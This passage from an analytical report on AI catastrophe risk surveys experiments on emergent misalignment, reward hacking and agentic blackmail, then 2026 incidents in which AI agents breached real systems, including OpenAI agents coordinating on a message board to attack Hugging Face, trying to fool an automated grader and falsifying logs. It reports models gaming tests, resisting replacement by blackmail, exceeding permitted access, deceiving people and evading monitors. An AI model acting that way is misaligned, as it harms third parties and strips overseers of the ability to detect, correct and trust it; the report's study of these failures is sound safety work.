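Changing one input can reverse the original comparison, even if everyone acts independently. If a malevolent actor's yearly chance of obtaining a powerful system rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the two groups pose the same total risk. At 3 per cent, the malevolent actors' total risk is about 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the ordinary teams. One developer could cause a much larger rise by publishing the parameters of a powerful model.

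Even with the same inputs, the ranking can also change depending on how long a malevolent actor is assumed to have a system. The original calculation allows one year, but someone who steals a model can keep the copy. If each actor who obtains one has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in that year and in every later year, the total risk from the fifty actors over the decade rises from 9.5 to about 40 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, since defences improve and old models fall behind, but this assumption makes more difference than tripling the chance of theft.

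### Why past experience can't supply the numbers

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because there have been many houses and many fires. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind this report considers, and a record of zero is compatible with a wide range of risks. Suppose ten independent teams worked for ten years without causing a catastrophe. If each team's yearly risk were 3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of such a record. By the usual statistical standard, the record would therefore barely rule out a yearly risk of 3 per cent per team. To rule out anything above 0.2 per cent, the ten teams would need about 150 years without a catastrophe.

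If the teams always fail together, the ten years provide ten observations instead of a hundred, and a yearly risk of about 26 per cent would still be compatible with them. The systems also change over time, so a year in which a company safely sold a simple chatbot is weak evidence about a year in which it runs thousands of capable agents. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that no such catastrophe has happened.

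The inputs for malevolent actors are no easier to observe. There is no reliable count of people planning mass murder, and a company may never learn that someone has copied its model. The chance that an equipped attacker succeeds also depends on defences that nobody has tested against such an attack.

Researchers can count smaller failures and failed attacks, which are much more common than catastrophes. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from those counts, they would also need to know what fraction of such events would grow into one. Carlsmith's premise 5 is an estimate of this kind. He gives a 40 per cent chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the permanent loss of human control, but this is a personal judgement, because nobody has yet seen AI cause damage on that scale.

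## Experiments on whether standard training produces dangerous behaviour

Researchers have no AI catastrophe to study, but they can observe how models behave in tests. Since 2025 they have run many experiments on whether models will act harmfully when nobody intended them to. The results bear most directly on whether a team acting in good faith and using standard methods can produce a dangerous system at all.

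A system could cause a catastrophe without a malicious user only if it had both a tendency to act harmfully and the ability to do enormous damage. Most of the experiments measure only the tendency. In tests of ability, researchers usually instruct a model to attack something and record whether it succeeds, so the results are weak evidence of what it would do unasked.

### Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training

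In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing insecure code, which has flaws a hacker could exploit. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. This was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so the effect doesn't depend on one developer's methods.

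Betley and colleagues compared these models with others trained on secure code, and with some trained on insecure code presented as educational. Neither comparison group showed the broad misbehaviour. The educational code was insecure too, so the misbehaviour seems to depend on what the code implies about an assistant that would give it to an unsuspecting user.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the framing could matter. Suppose a model can answer either like a trustworthy assistant or like a malicious one, and the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the trustworthy one. The malicious assistant puts insecure code in half of its answers, and the trustworthy one does so by mistake in one answer out of 100, so the malicious one is 50 times as likely to give an insecure answer. A statistician who saw one insecure answer would cut the odds to 20 to 1, and after a second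 would favour the malicious assistant by 2.5 to 1. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both assistants would have supplied it, and the odds would not have changed. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, but becoming more malicious in general is one way for a model to get better at reproducing the insecure answers, so training may have that effect.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. That may be part of the explanation, but not all further training can erode safety in this way, because training on secure code did not produce the same effect.

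Ordinary developers use reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which can accidentally reward cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research and cooperating with people who had harmful aims.

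The proposed mechanism runs as follows:

1. The training process runs tests on the model's program and rewards the model if the program passes, whether or not it really works.
2. The model tries something that makes the tests pass without solving the problem. The reward strengthens this habit.
3. The model learned about cheating from human writing, where people who cheat often lie and cover things up as well. Adjusting the parameters to make cheating more likely therefore makes related kinds of bad behaviour more likely too.
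4. The change persists in situations where there are no tests to pass, and the model misbehaves there as well.

The experiment shows directly that a model can learn to cheat and then misbehave elsewhere. The explanation in step 3 is a hypothesis, but the researchers found good evidence for it. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. This matches the result with educational code, since cheating with permission doesn't imply dishonesty.

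Both sides of the debate can cite this study. Good-faith training on real tasks produced a model that tried to sabotage safety research, but a small change to the instructions mostly prevented this. However, a developer would have to suspect the problem before making the change, and the usual safety training could hide it. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent.

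The researchers made cheating more likely than in a typical training run by supplying the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks. Either condition could also arise by accident, because public text describes many such tricks and developers don't find every flaw in their tasks. Cheating is common in recent models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

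### Harmless goals in difficult situations

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, without giving them any special training first. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read sensitive information and could send emails without approval. It then faced either replacement by a newer version or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company, for example by blackmailing an official, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

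Nobody had asked for this behaviour. It appeared in models from every developer, which suggests a weakness in their shared methods, so the teams' risks probably aren't independent.

Critics reasonably object that such scenarios are contrived, since the designers left the model no harmless way to achieve its goal. In a passage from its account that appears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it knew of no cases in real use at the time.

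A test of this kind estimates how often a model acts harmfully once it is in a particular situation. Predicting harm in ordinary use also requires knowing how often that situation occurs, which the test does not measure. For example, if one task in a million puts a model in that situation, and it then acts harmfully 20 per cent of the time, ten million tasks would produce about two harmful acts.

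AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* accepts this criticism and adds that alarming behaviour can have an ordinary cause. For example, a model that deletes an important file may have misunderstood conflicting instructions.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to separate these explanations. They built 11 test environments and identified 12 features that they could switch on or off independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they would matter to a system pursuing a goal. These included a threat to shut the model down, human monitoring, and a conflict between the model's goal and what people wanted. The other six included the date in the scenario and an explicit instruction not to misbehave. The researchers switched features on and off at random in more than 600,000 evaluations of 23 models, and measured how the rate of unsanctioned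 behaviour changed.

The strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour (roughly 30 to 70 per cent across models), which suggests that the misbehaviour was not just confusion. Giving a model an explicit goal raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5, as did implying that people had different aims. Either change would raise a rate of 10 per cent to about 14 per cent, or 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

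The other half came from features that shouldn't matter to a purely goal-driven system. Telling a model not to do things that people would disapprove of had one of the larger effects, as did encouraging it to consult people. The exact split means little because, as AISI acknowledges, a different choice of features would have changed it. AISI also can't tell whether a conflict of goals makes a model work against people or merely draws its attention to the opportunity. But the result is evidence against the idea that all the earlier examples were accidents of wording.

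More capable models weren't generally more strategic, although there was some evidence that they reacted more strongly to goal conflicts. If dangerous tendencies grew steadily with ability, the trend would probably have been clearer.

Other tests found little evidence of dangerous behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do the work. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that, as of December 2025, AISI had seen no harmful spontaneous behaviour in the models it had tested, and had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only under tightly controlled conditions.

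### AISI's test of July 2026

Seven months later, AISI did see harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for, and this time it reached the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find their way through a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents access to the open internet and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

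In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity.

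AISI also accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. An error in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond it. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named some they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

These mistakes make the result less alarming but don't fully explain it, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. An unclear rule about the internet might lead an agent to visit the wrong website, but it's a weak excuse for deceiving a stranger. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training.

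The mistakes also resemble those any competent team might make. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as the models improved. The extent and severity of what its agents did surprised AISI, even though it specialises in testing dangerous AI, which is a reason to doubt that less specialised teams would anticipate such behaviour.

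### Whether confusion explains the behaviour

The agents may have thought that everything they touched was part of the exercise. AISI couldn't determine whether this was so in its own test. Anthropic investigated the same possibility after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during the company's cyber evaluations. It took the record of what a model had seen and done up to some point, altered some of the evidence in it, and ran the model again from there.

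Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name closely matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic added either evidence that the company was real or a warning that the model had no permission to enter its systems. The reruns gave these results:

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to get past security or scanned the system | Took either kind of action |
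|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A direct note to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already described it as real in its reasoning but still treated it as part of the exercise. In these reruns, questions of ownership or permission came up in its reasoning only 1.5 per cent of the time. A clear prohibition stopped the model completely, which is encouraging, but only for developers who foresee the mistake.

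Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but it continued its attack about as often when Anthropic made the evidence against this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic had earlier given more credit to Mythos 5's own explanation, but concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

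Anthropic then simulated the situation, with a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their rates may therefore overstate how often they would take such actions on a real network.

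None of this proves that reinforcement learning caused the problem. Anthropic searched its training for a root cause and didn't find one. The biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but didn't become more frequent as training went on, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the rewards strengthened it. So a good-faith team using standard methods produced a model with a dangerous tendency and couldn't say exactly how, even with full access to the training records.

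Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the tendency was either. Pinker expects engineers to test a system before giving it power, and Anthropic did test its models, but it had never tried the kind of situation that turned out to matter, a cyber exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

### Two rankings of the same models

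AISI later compared three OpenAI models in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. AISI then tightened the instructions to restrict the model to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated targets outside that list.

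AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of these results. If Astra recognised that nothing was real, its behaviour might reveal little about what it would do in a real company, and the results could look too alarming. But a model that recognises a test might also behave better in it than it would elsewhere, so good results could be too reassuring, as Karnofsky worried.

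OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own tests, in which Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The gap was smaller in simulated coding work, where serious misbehaviour was about half as common in Astra as in Sol.

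Both rankings could be correct. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so a less capable model will get a lower score even if it is equally willing to attack. This may explain part of Sol's lower rate, although Astra also attempted a wider range of unsanctioned activities more often. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to avoid failures OpenAI already knew about, and this training may not have carried over to AISI's unfamiliar setting. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain very large improvements in some tests alongside a worse result in another.

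A catastrophe could come from a rare failure in an unusual setting, so AISI's result deserves more weight here than it would in a comparison of everyday reliability. OpenAI's office tests are better evidence about the average task. OpenAI cautions in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

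### Whether developers can train the behaviour out

Optimists about ordinary teams can point to how often retraining helps. The change of instructions stopped cheating from spreading, and Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, including on a test kept out of training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an automated agent could reduce several safety failures with little human help, including political bias and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

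The most systematic evidence on this side is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten common problems, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to choose what to do next.

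Each problem had three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore close 75 per cent of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low for a method that works on some tests but not others. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

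The agents found an effective method for each of the ten problems, and the top method for each beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always helped in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while human researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent.

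The comparison with people is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts. This matters little here, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a team with a modest budget could afford this kind of safety research. If many alignment problems are this easy to reduce, careful ordinary teams have a much better chance of avoiding dangerous systems than the case for default doom suggests.

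The main experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading systems. The agents also reduced all ten problems together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which is more reassuring. None of these experiments used a model that could break into hardened networks or recognise subtle signs that it was being tested.

A mitigation that closes 85 per cent of a gap still leaves 15 per cent, which may be acceptable in a chat assistant but not in an agent that could do irreversible damage. The methods also needed good tests. When agents aimed at only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so a company that trained against a single measure might get a better score without a safer model.

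Chen and colleagues are optimistic only about "well-characterized failures", for which somebody has already worked out what to measure. The failures of Mythos 5 didn't fit that description until after they had happened. AISI's test of Astra drew on earlier incidents, and the institute still considers finding new kinds of failure an unsolved problem. Fixes that work for a single agent may also not work for groups of agents. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

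The experiments suggest that developers can often reduce a problem with little effort once they know about it and can measure it. How safe this makes ordinary teams depends on whether the first serious example of each new problem is small enough to survive.

### What the models are able to do

When a model writes insecure code or blackmails someone in a fictional company, that is a warning sign but not a catastrophe. A chatbot that writes hateful answers might have a terrible tendency but almost no ability to act on it. Evidence about models' ability to cause harm comes mainly from tests in which the model does what its testers ask.

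In December 2026, AISI published the results of one such test, which Help Net Security covered in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had designed a simulated company network to be hard to attack and had not planted a route in. Testers told each model to gain control of the company's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

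This is evidence of serious ability, but the test conditions helped the attacker. The safeguards were off again, no people or AI systems were responding to the attack, and AISI had disabled some of the network's protections for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and unlike those of most real companies. A deputy technical chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

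The testers had ordered the attack, so the result is not evidence about misalignment. But the same model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2 per cent of AISI's simulated runs. An ordinary company that intended no harm has therefore built a system that has shown both considerable skill at attacking and a tendency to attack things it shouldn't. Multiplying the two success rates would not give the chance of a real disaster, because the tests used different targets and both left out the company's usual safeguards.

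Taking over one network is also far from causing a catastrophe. A system would have to do damage on a vast scale, or keep operating while people tried to stop it, and none of these experiments demonstrated either. In its own cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and one of the models had repeatedly tried to abandon its task.

That is reassuring about the scenario in which a model secretly wants power for itself. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's argument that a capable planner will find harmful steps useful for almost any goal. Mythos 5, for example, was trying to solve the exercise it had been given. In AISI's July test, a volunteer stopped the model's most serious attempt by rejecting a suspicious piece of code, and the institute noted that in several cases nothing more dependable than human vigilance had stood in the way.

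## Incidents at leading developers and how they responded

In 2026 several leading developers discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody at these companies wanted this. These cases are better evidence than laboratory tests of how an ordinary team behaves when its system does something dangerous.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report about it on 26 August, the same day that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth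 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, and is told that any other method counts as a failure. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters its products use to block hacking. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

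The tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task can only give up or look for a way round the rules, and these agents rarely gave up. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public.

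On 8 July some agents noticed they could leave messages for one another in a service OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. Three hours after the main message board opened, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and handed out jobs, with one agent sending hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents recruited others that had little working time left, persuading them to give up their own tasks for experiments that might help the group.

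About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help one another. Confusion about permission therefore explains this case less well than it explains some of the Claude break-ins.

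### What the agents were trying to achieve

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's own report describes the attack in much the same way. METR examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and came to a different conclusion.

Within hours of opening the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that an automated judge would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the judge worked so that they could fool it.

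OpenAI wasn't using such a judge, so any of these agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, about 700 agents broke into a company while looking for a way to get past one.

An agent that wants to find the answers and one that wants to deceive whoever marks its work are both reward hacking, but they call for different precautions. A developer could deal with the first by keeping the answers off the internet. That wouldn't stop the second, and stricter marking might give it more reason to try. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's records expressed a clear interest in tampering with the evidence of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the records contained some falsified entries, all of them small tests of the method.

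In the cases METR saw, the agents named only the automated judge as their target, not a person. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring about what the agents were trying to do, but a falsified record would mislead a human investigator just as well.

METR's conclusion about motive is the best available, but it isn't certain. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

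### The damage and its discovery

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers (processes that handle users' data) in Hugging Face's live dataset service. They also took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, citing a later lawsuit, reports that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

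Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's staff found the connection only because they were investigating a separate problem. On 19 July an alert led them to agents that were interfering with the company's own research systems, and they found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. On 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. The attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

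Neither company can take much credit for ending the attack, either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but couldn't find out what it was. Most of the activity had died away by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

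The incidents had begun two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a task it couldn't complete without internet access, and it tried and failed to break out. Four days later another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service they used to communicate, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

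Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, although OpenAI did act in July. It repaired the software thoroughly, taking the service offline and reporting the flaw to its maker, as a competent security team would after an ordinary break-in. The repair didn't last because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company went back to giving them impossible tasks. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood the significance of agents communicating with one another.

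The delay also affected training, because OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later searched its records and found that some agents had earned rewards by breaking the rules. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. Cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs that led to this model. This is the clearest example so far of standard training strengthening a dangerous habit at a leading developer.

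### Other cases

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. The Decoder adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes cases at OpenAI that came to light in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers an escape during training in September, and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the date of the escape.

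| Date | Developer | Cause | Harm | Time to disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Misconfigured cyber tests gave models a route to real systems | Three organisations breached; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Three to four months for the earliest | Anadolu Agency |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Agents in training went online to look for files their tasks lacked | Agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials | Two to three months | OpenAI |
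| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI | Impossible tasks, weak isolation and persistent agents | Hugging Face's live systems breached | Ten days from the start (five for Hugging Face) | OpenAI |
| Months before October 2026 | OpenAI | Agents acted without authorisation | Four incidents involving financial, medical and government data, two of which OpenAI rated critical | Months for the critical pair | Forlini |
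| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | A configuration error let an agent in training reach the internet | The agent queried an outside chatbot | About five days | The Straits Times; Press Trust of India |

In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 16 November, California alleges further incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and a public library of software packages. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI's agents of entering foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. No court has yet tested these claims.

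OpenAI did not discover the two critical incidents in Forlini's report until months after they happened, which delayed their disclosure. Missing the incidents was less dishonest than hiding them, but it was no better for anyone who relies on the company to notice when its agents escape.

### Human error and the model's part in it

Human error played a part in all the incidents whose causes are reasonably clear. In July, OpenAI's staff gave agents impossible tasks and let them all write to a shared service. They also didn't monitor the agents' reasoning in this kind of test, although the company mostly did when its own programmers used the models. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

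But nobody told the agents to look for a way out, and they had clear instructions about which methods to use. They discussed these restrictions at length and worked very hard to get round them.

Changing the setting while keeping the model helps separate their contributions. OpenAI repeated the test using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level, which suggests the setting mattered a great deal. But a hundredfold reduction might still leave seven attackers where there had been 700, and a single agent started the main message board.

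The other way is to change the model. Describing a different problem with a new model, OpenAI writes that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a barrier, whereas this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its test environment. This comparison is looser because OpenAI doesn't describe a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a barrier strong enough for last year's models may fail against this year's even if nobody weakens it. OpenAI can't simply remove the new model's persistence, which it wants because customers' difficult tasks require it.

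The distinction also becomes less clear when traced back to training. If engineers build a faulty task and the algorithm rewards an agent for exploiting the fault, the model's behaviour results from a human mistake. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A team that has to write a huge number of tasks will probably write some with serious faults.

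OpenAI calls the failure an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Both descriptions weaken the case for trusting developers to be competent, because a leading company either failed to prevent an attack it should have expected or didn't understand what it had built.

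An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. This is alarming evidence about ordinary teams, because it suggests that the problem comes from methods the companies share rather than from one firm's carelessness.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Calculating how often an agent does something like this would require the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and neither figure is available.

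According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time California sued, but had told the state's investigators about more than 80. It has also informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These figures cover only detected incidents, and they may be consistent, since one loss of control can affect several organisations and many of the 80 may have involved no successful attack.

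Agents can also make themselves harder to find. In October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, though they didn't report that any agent had used it. A company with such a gap in its monitoring can't treat a month without detected incidents as proof that none occurred.

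The number of safe runs is also hard to establish. OpenAI has reviewed millions of records from training and testing, but it withheld some of the relevant figures from METR's published report as trade secrets. Even a full total would make the failure rate look lower than it is, because it would include runs in which the agent had no chance to attack anyone, such as summarising a document offline. It is unclear whether the July attack should count as one failure or 700, because the agents influenced one another.

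Suppose a company has noticed 80 incidents. If an incident could have occurred in a million of its runs, the rate is one in 12,500 runs. If one could have occurred in 100 million, the rate is one in 1.25 million. If the company notices only a tenth of its incidents, the true rate is ten times as high in either case. With these invented but not unreasonable figures, the highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest.

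Outside investigators could narrow the estimate of how many incidents went undetected with a method that biologists use to count animals. If the company finds 80 incidents and a separate team finds 20, including 16 that the company also found, then the company has found 80 per cent of the outside team's cases, and the best estimate of the total is 100. This works only if both teams search the same records and neither is especially likely to miss the incidents that the other missed, but both would probably miss a well-hidden one.

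METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI pilot programme announced in November will give METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may examine only the models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to beforehand, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Such an audit could reveal a good deal about the runs it covers, but not the total number of incidents.

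### Whether developers stop when they see danger

The incidents also test LeCun's rule that developers who realise something isn't safe just don't build it, and OpenAI's response is real evidence in the rule's favour. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. OpenAI also says it paused some work with frontier models in its research clusters straight after the incident, and that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

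In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said it would delay its largest planned run while smaller ones produced "more evidence of alignment", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it started this run on 28 August.

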